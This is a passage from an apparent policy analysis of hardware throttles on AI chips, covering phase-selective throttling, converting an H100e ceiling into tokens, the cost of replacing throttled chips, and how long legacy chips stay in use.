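The cache capacity in the first row shrinks because the circuit reduces associativity, the number of places where the cache can store a given piece of data. A smaller cache slows prefill more than decode because the chip's cores reuse much more data from the L2 cache during prefill. When that data doesn't fit, they have to fetch it again from the much slower main memory. A longer delay slows decode more, because prefill involves enough arithmetic per byte to keep the cores busy while they wait, whereas in decode they sit idle.

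Ma and Forzani count this selectivity as an advantage because they want to slow particular AI work without disabling the chip for everything else. But it is a serious weakness in a limit on a whole fleet. The formula adds up one rate per chip, while a chip with a selective throttle has two, and the owner can choose which one applies.

Suppose the throttle in the worked example cuts decode to 0.25 of its full speed but prefill only to 0.97, and that an unthrottled H100 serving this party's users would spend half its time on each phase. Ma and Forzani's delay circuit would have roughly this effect on speeds at a slightly milder setting. The party could assign 82,000 throttled chips to prefill, where they would deliver about 79,500 H100e. Its 40,000 legacy chips and the other 158,000 throttled chips would handle decode and also deliver about 79,500 H100e. The total is 159,000 H100e, well over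 the ceiling, even though the fleet contains exactly the permitted number of chips.

Part of the excess arises even if the party never separates the phases. A throttled chip that handles whole requests takes about 2.5 times as long as an H100, rather than four times, because it loses almost no time in prefill. It delivers 0.40 H100e, which brings the fleet to 135,000 H100e. Separating the phases adds the remaining 24,000.

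The result depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Share of an unthrottled H100's time spent on decode | Highest fleet rate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 108,000 |
| 50 percent | 159,000 |
| 10 percent | 273,000 |

A service that reads long documents and gives short answers would be near the bottom of the table, while one whose models reason at length would be near the top. A regulator cannot rely on either workload, because the party can change what it runs. Manufacturers might also comply in different ways, some with a small cache and others with a longer delay. A party with half its work in each phase could then buy equal numbers of both types, use each for the phase it is good at, and lose only about 3 percent of the chips' combined speed.

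The calculation assumes that operators can move work between groups of chips without overhead. In practice, they can move it fairly well, even between different kinds of chip. *HAWK* (2026), a study of serving models on mixed hardware, assigns prefill to GPUs and decode to NPUs, another kind of AI processor. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) explains that Huawei's cloud service also uses different chips for the two phases to save money. *SPAD* mentions using H100s for prefill and older A100s for decode, which is close to what the owner of a mixed fleet would want.

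The separation has drawbacks. The prefill chips must send each user's key-value cache to the decode chips, and if one group is too small, the other has to wait for it. *Cronus* (2025) describes this problem in a system with powerful chips for prefill and weak ones for decode. The weak chips ran out of memory for the caches, and the powerful ones were periodically idle. In the worked example, the operator can balance the groups by moving throttled chips between them, but 159,000 H100e is still an upper bound.

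The safe choice is to set *c* at the rate for the less affected phase. With the delay throttle, *c* would then be 0.97 and the party could hold only about 62,000 new chips, so the throttle would have almost no effect. A slower memory clock affects both phases, and at the setting in the table, *c* would be 0.40 and the party could hold 150,000. A designer could also combine a smaller cache with a longer delay, which would presumably leave about a fifth of the speed in each phase. Ma and Forzani tested combinations only at milder settings, where each restriction alone halves the speed. Most pairs slowed the chip less than they would have if their separate effects had multiplied, so a regulator would have to measure the effect of any combination rather than calculate it.

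All these figures come from a simulation of one chip design, which Nvidia released in 2020. Ma and Forzani implemented their circuits only in the simulator. To estimate the effect on complete models, they added up the running times of the five main operations in three open models, leaving out smaller operations, and found the same pattern. They expect the trends to hold on newer chips but accept that the exact sensitivities may change, so it would be a mistake to use 0.20 or 0.97 in a rule for an untested chip.

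Operators might also be able to weaken a delay throttle by changing the work they run. When Ma and Forzani made the multiplications larger, the delay lost its advantage over the other restrictions between 512 and 1,024 rows. In decode, the number of rows corresponds to the number of users in a batch. An operator with enough memory could use batches of several thousand users, and decode would then respond to the throttle much as prefill does. The attention step in decode was also far less sensitive to the delay than the rest of decode. It took little of the total time in their tests, where no conversation exceeded 4,096 tokens, but it would take much more with contexts of 100,000 tokens. A test of the delivered rate should include both large batches and long contexts.

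### Converting the ceiling into tokens

A ceiling in H100e gives little idea of how much AI output it permits. A rough conversion uses three numbers:

tokens per second = peak FLOP/s × utilisation / (2 × active parameters)

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a small part of the total. Each token takes 2 operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 8-bit precision, 100,000 H100s have a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 20 percent utilisation, they can generate 4 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹¹), or 200 million, tokens per second. If each stream (one continuous output, such as a chat reply or the work of one AI agent) runs at 50 tokens per second, the fleet could sustain 4 million streams at once.

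The inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses the same rule for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, and assumes between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters and a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent. Applied to the ceiling, those ranges give:

| Active parameters | Utilisation | Tokens per second | Streams at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
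| 50 billion | 30 percent | 600 million | 12 million |
| 100 billion | 20 percent | 200 million | 4 million |
| 300 billion | 5 percent | 17 million | 330,000 |

The middle estimate is about 17 trillion tokens a day, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 19 trillion for GPT-5. Epoch AI equates its figure to about 7 million human workers on the tasks the model could do, but the 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million workers, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

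The largest omission is the distinction between input and output, since the formula counts every token the model processes, including the prompt. If a typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, only one token in nine is output, and the fleet produces about 22 million output tokens per second, enough for 440,000 streams. With 128,000 tokens of input and the same output, it produces about 1.6 million per second, enough for 31,000 streams. Operators can recover some of this lost output by storing the key-value caches of recurring prompts, such as standard instructions, so the chips do not have to process them again.

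Each token also takes more operations when the prompt is long. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, estimates the operations per token as 2(*N* − *E*) + 4*LHQS*, where *N* is the number of active parameters, *E* the number of parameters in the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, *L* the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads in each layer, *Q* the size of a head and *S* the length of the text so far. The last term counts the operations for attention, which the simple rule leaves out. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads of size 128, this term adds about 15 percent at 8,000 tokens and equals the first term at about 53,000. At 128,000 tokens, each token takes 3.4 times as many operations as the simple rule gives.

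A fleet's utilisation also varies. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which predicts the performance of AI services without running them, includes a simple model that sets H100 utilisation at 45 percent for prefill and 30 percent for decode. Measurements tend to be lower. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill and 22,300 output tokens per second in decode for each server of eight H100s. DeepSeek's model has 37 billion active parameters, so these speeds imply utilisation of about 24 percent in prefill and 10 percent in decode. For requests with eight times as much input as output, the average would be about 21 percent, which supports the 20 percent in the example.

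However, an operator may not be able to combine 20 percent utilisation with 50 tokens per second for every user. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives the best total throughput at several speeds per user, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 30 tokens per second for each user, one chip processed 1,388 tokens per second in total. At 50 it processed 982, and at 100 only 249. Throughput falls because faster streams require smaller batches, which leave more of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. At 50 tokens per second per user, utilisation was less than 4 percent. If the same utilisation held for the 100-billion-parameter model, and prompt tokens were excluded, the ceiling would support about 80,000 streams instead of 4 million.

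A better estimate has to include memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data separately, then adjusts both to match 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, chips achieve 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. Epoch AI applied this method to 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, all running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips, with the same total in H100e, could produce 500 million, one fortieth as many.

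Some techniques, such as speculative decoding, raise output without adding chips. A small model proposes the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that this increases total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

A regulator who wants to limit output directly would have to specify the model, prompt length and speed per user, and update the limit whenever any of them changed. A ceiling in H100e avoids this, as long as officials do not present it as a limit on the number of AI agents. Under a ceiling of 100,000 H100e, a party that switches from a model with 100 billion active parameters to an equally capable one with 50 billion can run about twice as many agents.

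## Estimating what it costs to recover the rate with more throttled chips

If nobody limits how many chips a party has, it can offset any throttle by adding more. How well the throttle works then depends on what the extra chips cost and whether anyone can supply them. The replacement ratio is the number of throttled chips that do the work of one unthrottled chip:

replacement ratio = 1 / *f*

Here *f* is the throttle fraction. The cost multiplier is the factor by which the throttle raises the price of the same inference rate:

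cost multiplier = *K*ₜ / (*f* × *K*ᵤ)

*K*ₜ is the lifetime cost of a throttled chip and *K*ᵤ that of an unthrottled one. Both include the purchase price and the chip's share of networking, electricity and space.

A hypothetical chip costs $50,000 over its life, and a version throttled to a tenth of its speed costs $23,000. The party needs ten throttled chips to replace one unthrottled chip, so it pays $230,000 instead of $50,000, or 4.6 times as much for the same capacity. It would avoid a loss only if each throttled chip cost $5,000 or less.

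With the milder throttle in the worked example, the party needs 240,000 throttled chips to supply 60,000 H100e. At the same two prices, those chips cost $5.5 billion, compared with $3 billion for 60,000 unthrottled chips, a multiplier of 1.84.

A ceiling has to be based on the highest rate a throttled chip can reach on any inference work. But to estimate what a party will pay, the regulator should base *f* on the work that party actually runs.

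### Networking, power and space

A manufacturer can sell a throttled chip at a discount, but it still needs a network connection, electricity and a place in a rack. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) divides the cost of an AI cluster into 71 percent for servers, 19 percent for the network between them and 10 percent for energy, using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that trained leading models. The next table applies those shares to the $50,000 chip and assumes that the throttled chip needs the same network connection and uses half as much electricity.

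| | One unthrottled chip | One throttled chip | Ten throttled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $35,500 | $11,000 | $110,000 |
| Networking | $9,500 | $9,500 | $95,000 |
| Energy | $5,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $23,000 | $230,000 |

The server cost has to fall by more than two thirds for the total to be $23,000. Even if the manufacturer gave the throttled chips away, networking and energy for ten of them would cost $120,000, or 2.4 times the full cost of one unthrottled chip.

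However, these shares come from training clusters, which need fast networks throughout. An operator that runs only inference can connect its servers more cheaply. With no networking cost, the multiplier in this example would be 3.3.

Power can be harder to obtain than money. According to IFP, a server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. At that level, the 240,000 throttled chips in the worked example would draw about 306 megawatts before cooling, compared with 77 megawatts for 60,000 unthrottled chips. A throttle that lowers the clock would reduce the throttled fleet's draw, but probably not to 77 megawatts, because memory and idle circuits keep drawing power.

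IFP estimated in April 2025 that about 2,700 chips need 85 racks, which take up some 200 square metres of floor space including aisles. At that density, the throttled chips would need about 18,000 square metres and the unthrottled ones 4,500.

Prices are sometimes roughly proportional to speed, and then these other costs make up most of the penalty. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compares the H100 with Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 38 percent of its 16-bit speed. The Ascend cost about $16,000 and the H100 originally sold for $44,000, so both gave buyers about the same arithmetic speed per dollar. But matching one H100 takes 2.6 Ascends, with a combined rated power of about 1,050 watts, compared with 700 watts for the H100.

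### The H20

The best real evidence on replacement comes from Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China to comply with US limits on arithmetic speed. It is a slower design rather than a throttled H100, but the effect resembles a throttle on arithmetic alone:

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 0.15 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 0.15 |
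| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.21 |
| Bandwidth to other chips in the server | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.00 |

A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the rated speed of one H100. Yet *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), written when Nvidia had only samples of the H20, described the chip as over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. IFP repeated the figure in April 2025 as a general statement about inference. Somala was more careful in *Ban the H20* (March 2025), giving the H20 a 20 percent higher peak token rate and 25 percent less delay between tokens when batches are small.

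Erdil's formula for decode shows why batch size matters. An H20 running the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples can read the parameters 500 times per second, compared with about 410 for an H100. With more than 37 users in a batch, however, the H20's arithmetic units limit its total output to 18,500 tokens per second.

| Users per chip | H100 (tokens per second) | H20 (tokens per second) | H20 relative to H100 | Purchase cost of the same output |
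|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 500 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 37 | 15,300 | 18,500 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 41,000 | 18,500 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 124,000 | 18,500 | 0.15 | 1.8 |

The last column shows the cost multiplier for the purchase price alone, using IFP's estimate of about $12,000 for the H20 and the original price of $44,000 for the H100. If the H100 cost $25,000, the multiplier with 300 users would be 3.2. For small batches, the H20 was the cheaper way to buy inference, even though its rated speed was less than a sixth of the H100's.

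The table leaves out the key-value caches, which can change the result in either direction. According to Erdil, long conversations make memory bandwidth the limit at any batch size in most open models with standard attention, which favours the H20. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a different attention method that shrinks the cache by over 90 percent but needs more arithmetic. Erdil calculates that arithmetic can limit such models once the text reaches about 10,000 tokens, where the H20's slow arithmetic would matter again. The cost multiplier of a throttle can therefore change when developers redesign their models, even if the chips stay the same.

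SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Nvidia produced more than a million H20s in 2024, and Somala thinks most of them went to China. Some of those chips may not have been delivered that year, but Blablová and Rahman also cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips of all types reached China legally in 2024. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100s by rated speed, but about 1.2 million H100s in small-batch decode.

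Orders for H20s continued to grow in early 2025, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips. In April, the US Department of Commerce imposed a licence requirement, which froze the orders. Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences, but Chinese regulators banned imports of the chip later that year. IFP estimates from sales that Nvidia produced 460,000 H20s in 2025, less than half as many as in 2024.

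In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of the much faster H200, but those sales also stalled. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that by the time Nvidia had permission, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. Chinese companies had accumulated inference capacity despite the limit on each chip's speed, and sales collapsed only after the two governments restricted purchases.

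### H200 and Blackwell clusters

IFP's December 2025 analysis estimates how much more a buyer pays to match a cluster of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, with older H200s. It finds that for training, an H200 cluster as fast as a B300 cluster costs about 50 percent more. For inference, the H200 cluster costs between one and five times as much, depending on the workload.

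IFP's inputs show where the training premium comes from. A server with eight B300s performs 36 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and rents for $41.24 an hour. A server with eight H200s performs 16 × 10¹⁵ and rents for $22.58. The buyer therefore needs 2.25 H200 servers for each B300 server, with these results:

| | Share of the B300 cluster's cost | H200 cost relative to B300 | Contribution to total |
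|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 0.71 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Networking | 0.19 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 0.10 | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.45 |

More than half of the premium comes from networking. The lower price of an H200 makes up for most of its lower speed, but every additional server needs the same network equipment.

The B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China, would have had about half the B300's performance at about half its price. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that buyers could "just buy 2x the chips", but IFP estimated that a B30A cluster would cost 20 percent more than an equally fast B300 cluster. IFP's cost shares give a premium of 19 percent if the total cost of servers and energy stays the same and the cost of networking doubles.

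For inference, IFP first considers memory bandwidth. A dollar of hourly rent buys 1.7 terabytes per second with H200s and 1.55 with B300s, so on work that depends mainly on bandwidth, the older chip is at least as good a buy. Nvidia, on the other hand, advertised a thirtyfold inference advantage for Blackwell. IFP breaks that number down as follows:

- A factor of 2 comes from running the Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers and the H200s with 8-bit numbers. Developers were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic at scale.
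- A factor of 3.5 comes from the network. Blackwell systems connect 72 chips with very fast links, while Nvidia's current H200 systems connect only eight.
- A factor of 2.5 disappears when the comparison is made per dollar instead of per chip.

Together these account for a factor of 17.5 and leave an advantage of about 1.7. The networking step is the weakest. IFP argues that buyers might be able to connect H200s in larger groups because Nvidia once marketed a system linking 256 of them, but Nvidia no longer appears to sell it. Without such a system, industry experts told IFP, H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much for large mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) at normal commercial speeds. The top of IFP's range therefore comes from unnamed experts rather than a published test.

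The range also depends on how fast each user wants an answer. In Nvidia's figures, Blackwell's per-chip advantage dropped from 30 times to 5 times when each user received only four tokens per second. A party running slow background jobs on throttled chips would therefore pay a much smaller premium than one running a fast chatbot.

IFP opposed large exports of H200s, and a low premium supports its position because it means China could do a lot with them. The training estimate also assumes that rental prices are proportional to purchase prices and that developers train with 8-bit numbers. The B300 is three times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit numbers, and the H200 does not support 4-bit numbers. If developers could use that speed fully, an equally fast H200 cluster would cost about 4.4 times as much as a B300 cluster.

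### Whether enough chips are available

A cost multiplier assumes the party can buy as many chips as it wants at a fixed price. But a throttled chip takes as much manufacturing capacity and memory to make as the same chip without a throttle, so a party that needs four times as many chips also needs four times the production. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025. The 240,000 throttled chips in the worked example are about 5 percent of that. Replacing all of OpenAI's December 2025 capacity with chips throttled to 0.25 H100e would take about 7 million chips, more than Nvidia's output for the year.

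Huawei's experience shows what happens when a manufacturer relies on quantity and production is tight. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), multiplied the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia were likely to make by the speed of each chip. It has two scenarios for Huawei:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
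| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent |

In the median case, Huawei's share is below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. It falls even though Huawei's output doubles each year, because the replacement ratio is growing too. McGuire calculates that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

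SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei's capacity but not about its short-term output. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, almost exactly McGuire's high case. McGuire quotes SemiAnalysis as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but in the September article Patel and colleagues forecast a similar number, 250,000 to 300,000, for 2026.

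Patel and colleagues predicted this drop because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. China had obtained about 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and they expected these to run out around the end of 2025. They thought the main Chinese producer, CXMT, could make only about 2 million stacks in 2026. Processors were no longer scarce, and they estimated that with enough memory Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. By McGuire's measure, that many chips would still have only a little over 10 percent of Nvidia's computing power, and 300,000 would have less than 1 percent.

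Reports from late 2026 suggest that Huawei did better than the memory forecast but still could not meet demand. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data centre. A single customer is unlikely to take more than half of a year's production, so total output was probably above 300,000, unless the deliveries extend well into 2027. The Ascend 950 family uses memory that Huawei designed itself, which may have eased the shortage. But Huawei recently told customers that components were scarce and raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, which increases the purchase part of the cost multiplier by the same percentage.

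Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei also admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. McGuire had expected this chip, the first from Huawei to outperform the H200, in the fourth quarter of 2027, so the new date is early 2027. A faster chip lowers the replacement ratio, but only if Huawei can make enough of them. None of these reports gives a total for Huawei's production in 2026.

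Specifications can also make replacement look easier than it is. The 910C's specified 16-bit speed is 76 percent of the H100's, so 1.3 of them should replace one H100. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60 percent of the H100's performance, which raises the number to 1.7. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei sends engineers to major customers to help adapt their programs. A party that buys throttled versions of chips it already uses would avoid most of these costs.

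Huawei's difficulties therefore only partly indicate what a throttle would do. US and allied governments restrict the equipment that Chinese factories can buy and the memory that Huawei can import, which limits the number of chips as well as their speed. A company that can order throttled chips from Nvidia faces a much looser limit on quantity, as the million H20s of 2024 show.

### The speed of a single stream

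No number of throttled chips can fully restore the speed of a single output stream, because chips that share a model have to exchange results for every token. In a standard model they do this about four times per layer, so Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, needs about 320 exchanges per token.

In the simpler version of his model, Erdil gives the time per token on *n* chips, for batches small enough that memory is the limit, as

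time per token = 2*a*(√*n* − 1) + *pN* / (*nB*)

Here *a* is the number of exchanges per token times the delay between two neighbouring chips, about one microsecond. For Llama 3 70B, *a* is 0.32 milliseconds. The second term is the time to read the parameters, and it shrinks as the operator adds chips. The first term is the communication delay, and it grows. The total is smallest when

*n* = (*pN* / (*aB*))^(2/3)

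The following table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit parameters. It compares H100s with two hypothetical versions that have less memory bandwidth:

| Chips | Full bandwidth (tokens per second) | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 154 | 45 | 18 |
| 26 | 234 | 109 | 53 |
| 66 | 192 | 140 | 91 |
| 121 | 148 | 128 | 101 |
| 256 | 102 | 97 | 89 |

Throttling to a quarter slows the stream almost fourfold at 8 chips, but it makes little difference at 256 chips because the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for each other. No number of additional chips brings either throttled version back to 234 tokens per second.

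The formula exaggerates the slowdown in the largest groups because operators would switch to a more efficient communication pattern. Erdil's full model includes such a pattern and still has an optimum. In that model, each extra chip within a server adds 1.2 microseconds to an exchange, while each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds. This is why Blackwell's 72-chip systems have an advantage when users want fast answers.

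For large models, the highest possible speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth. Groq's chips provide some evidence for this. They have up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about 24 times the H100's, so they should be about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil found that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips. The H20 has 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so in the simple model it could reach about 253 tokens per second, slightly more than the H100.

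Communication delay lowers the maximum speed more than a matching cut in memory bandwidth does. If a throttle made every exchange between chips take four times as long, the maximum for Llama 3 70B would fall to about 102 tokens per second, compared with 140 when memory bandwidth falls to a quarter. An operator could not undo this by adding chips, because the optimal group would shrink to about ten. A regulator mainly worried about very fast AI systems could therefore throttle the links between chips. This would reduce the fleet's total rate much less, because the operator could run more copies on smaller groups of chips.

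Operators can recover some of the lost speed by changing the model or how they run it. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can halve the time per token, and that halving the bits per parameter reduces it by around 20 percent. Some models, such as Google's PaLM, run two parts of each layer at the same time, which can cut the number of exchanges from four to two. Speed is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size can run about twice as fast. An operator who already has the optimal number of throttled chips would have to use methods like these, because adding chips would slow the stream down.

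## Accounting for older chips that have no throttle

A party can also avoid buying extra throttled chips by using older chips that have no throttle. A limit built into hardware applies only to chips made after the rule takes effect, so chips already in use still run at full speed. In the worked example, each of the company's 40,000 legacy H100s does as much work as four new chips.

The throttle also raises what buyers would pay for a legacy chip. In the earlier cost example, an unthrottled H100 costs $50,000 over its life, of which $35,500 is for its share of a server and $14,500 is for networking and energy. Four chips throttled to 0.25 H100e each cost $92,000 over the same period. A buyer could therefore pay up to $77,500 for an unused H100 and its share of a server before throttled chips became cheaper. For an H100 with half its life left, the limit would be about $39,000, which is more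 than a new one cost before the rule.

Chips normally lose value because newer ones do the same work for less. To model Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI assumes prices fall 30 percent a year, which roughly matches reports that A100s and H100s sold for half their original price two years after release. Throttling newer chips would remove much of this competition. Shortages can also support the value of old chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly rental price of AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre that opened in 2024, and part of the newer Colossus 2.

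### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In 2021, Nvidia began selling throttled graphics cards when unthrottled ones were already in use. Miners were buying its GeForce gaming cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Nvidia could not meet the demand. In February it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that halved the card's hash rate (mining speed). In May it extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Announcing the extension in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling wrote that the limit did not apply to "cards already purchased".

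Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that Nvidia also exempted the RTX 3090, because its high price made it less attractive to miners. The RTX 3080 had been on sale since September 2020 and the 3060 Ti since December, so miners had five to eight months to buy these models at full speed. After that, they could tell from the label which cards to avoid. Smith expected the remaining unthrottled cards to sell out quickly.

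The effect on total mining speed is unclear. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reported in May that Ethereum's total hash rate had continued to grow in recent months. But only the RTX 3060 had the limit by then, and the first version had partly failed because of Nvidia's own mistake. Both accounts predate the sale of the other limited cards, so neither shows how the limit, which miners later defeated, affected resale prices or the network. Nvidia wanted miners to buy a separate line of mining products, which brought in $150 million in the first quarter of 2021, and was not trying to cap total mining.

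The case is better evidence about exempting older chips than about the effects of a throttle on AI chips. Nvidia could slow new cards within months, but it left existing customers' cards alone. It could also slow only Ethereum mining, which uses a card very differently from a game. A throttle on AI chips would slow the main work people buy them for, so owners of older chips would have a stronger reason to keep them.

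### The size and age of the existing stock

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. This total counts sales from 2022 onward for Nvidia and from later dates for other companies. Some of those chips were still waiting for installation. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six months.

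The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. A November 2026 entry in its *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the total would be around 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. Recent shipments support a number of this size. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything all companies had sold by the end of 2025.

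Growth may slow. Epoch AI has seen some sign of this since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia recently began shipping Rubin chips and had recorded no revenue from them by July 2026. Unless a throttle takes effect very soon, many of them will join the legacy stock.

The stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of what had been sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. Older chips contribute little. According to Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, which amount to 280,000 H100e, or 1.4 percent of the total.

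### How long chips stay in use

The working life of an AI chip is uncertain. Epoch AI considers three to six years likely for Nvidia's AI chips. In its earlier model of Nvidia's installed chips, it cited estimates from three to more than nine years and based its default on two records of failures:

- Ostrouchov and colleagues followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU.
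- During the training of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days. At that rate, each chip would fail about once every nine years.

Epoch AI chose an average life of five years, close to the geometric mean of three and nine years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Both failure records probably understate how long the hardware can last, because a failure does not always destroy the chip.

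Owners may also retire working chips when newer ones make better use of the same electricity and space. Throttling new chips weakens that motive, since the replacement would be slower than the old chip. Chip lifetimes from before throttling are therefore likely to underestimate how long older chips will stay in use, and a regulator should plan for the upper end of the range.

A chip generation's share of total computing power shrinks long before its chips go out of use. According to Epoch AI, older Nvidia generations tend to supply less than half of the installed computing power of Nvidia chips about four years after their introduction. The Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 62 percent of the total at the end of 2023 to 21 percent a year later. Ampere's total computing power fell by only 7 percent in that year, and almost all of the drop in share came from sales of newer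 Hopper chips such as the H100. Epoch AI calculated the 7 percent decline from its assumed chip lifetimes, so it is not independent evidence of how long chips last.

The leading developers switch to new chips quickly but still use older ones. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips supplied most of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, about a year after Nvidia first shipped them. Anthropic later leased Colossus 1, whose first chips were by then more than a year and a half old.

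### How fast the legacy stock retires

Suppose that sales have grown 2.5 times a year and that every chip lasts exactly five years. When the throttle takes effect, the stock has these ages:

| Age when the throttle takes effect | Share of the stock |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 61 percent |
| 1 to 2 years | 24 percent |
| 2 to 3 years | 10 percent |
| 3 to 4 years | 4 percent |
| 4 to 5 years | 2 percent |

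Three years later, every chip that was more than two years old at the start has retired. Those chips made up only about 15 percent of the stock, so 85 percent still runs. After four years, 61 percent still runs, and all of it retires during the fifth year. In general, if sales grow by a factor of *g* each year and chips last *m* years, the share that survives *t* years after the start is

surviving share = (1 − *g*^(*t* − *m*)) / (1 − *g*^(−*m*))

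The next table applies the formula to three lifetimes. The last column uses Epoch AI's assumption that lifetimes average five years but vary from chip to chip.

| Years after the start | 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life | Average of 5 years, with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 98 percent | 99 percent | 96 percent |
| 2 | 64 percent | 95 percent | 98 percent | 88 percent |
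| 3 | 0 | 85 percent | 94 percent | 73 percent |
| 4 | 0 | 61 percent | 84 percent | 51 percent |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 percent | 29 percent |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 percent |

Chip lifetimes vary, with some chips failing early and others still running after six years, so there is no clear date by which the whole stock will be gone. The share that survives depends less on how fast sales had been growing than on how long chips last. With a five-year life, 77 percent of the stock would still be running after three years if sales had only doubled each year, and 91 percent would be if sales had grown 3.3 times a year, which was Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the period since 2022.

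Legacy chips also supply a larger share of the world's inference after a throttle than they would without one. The table below assumes that chips last five years and that manufacturers' output, measured before any throttle, continues to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year.

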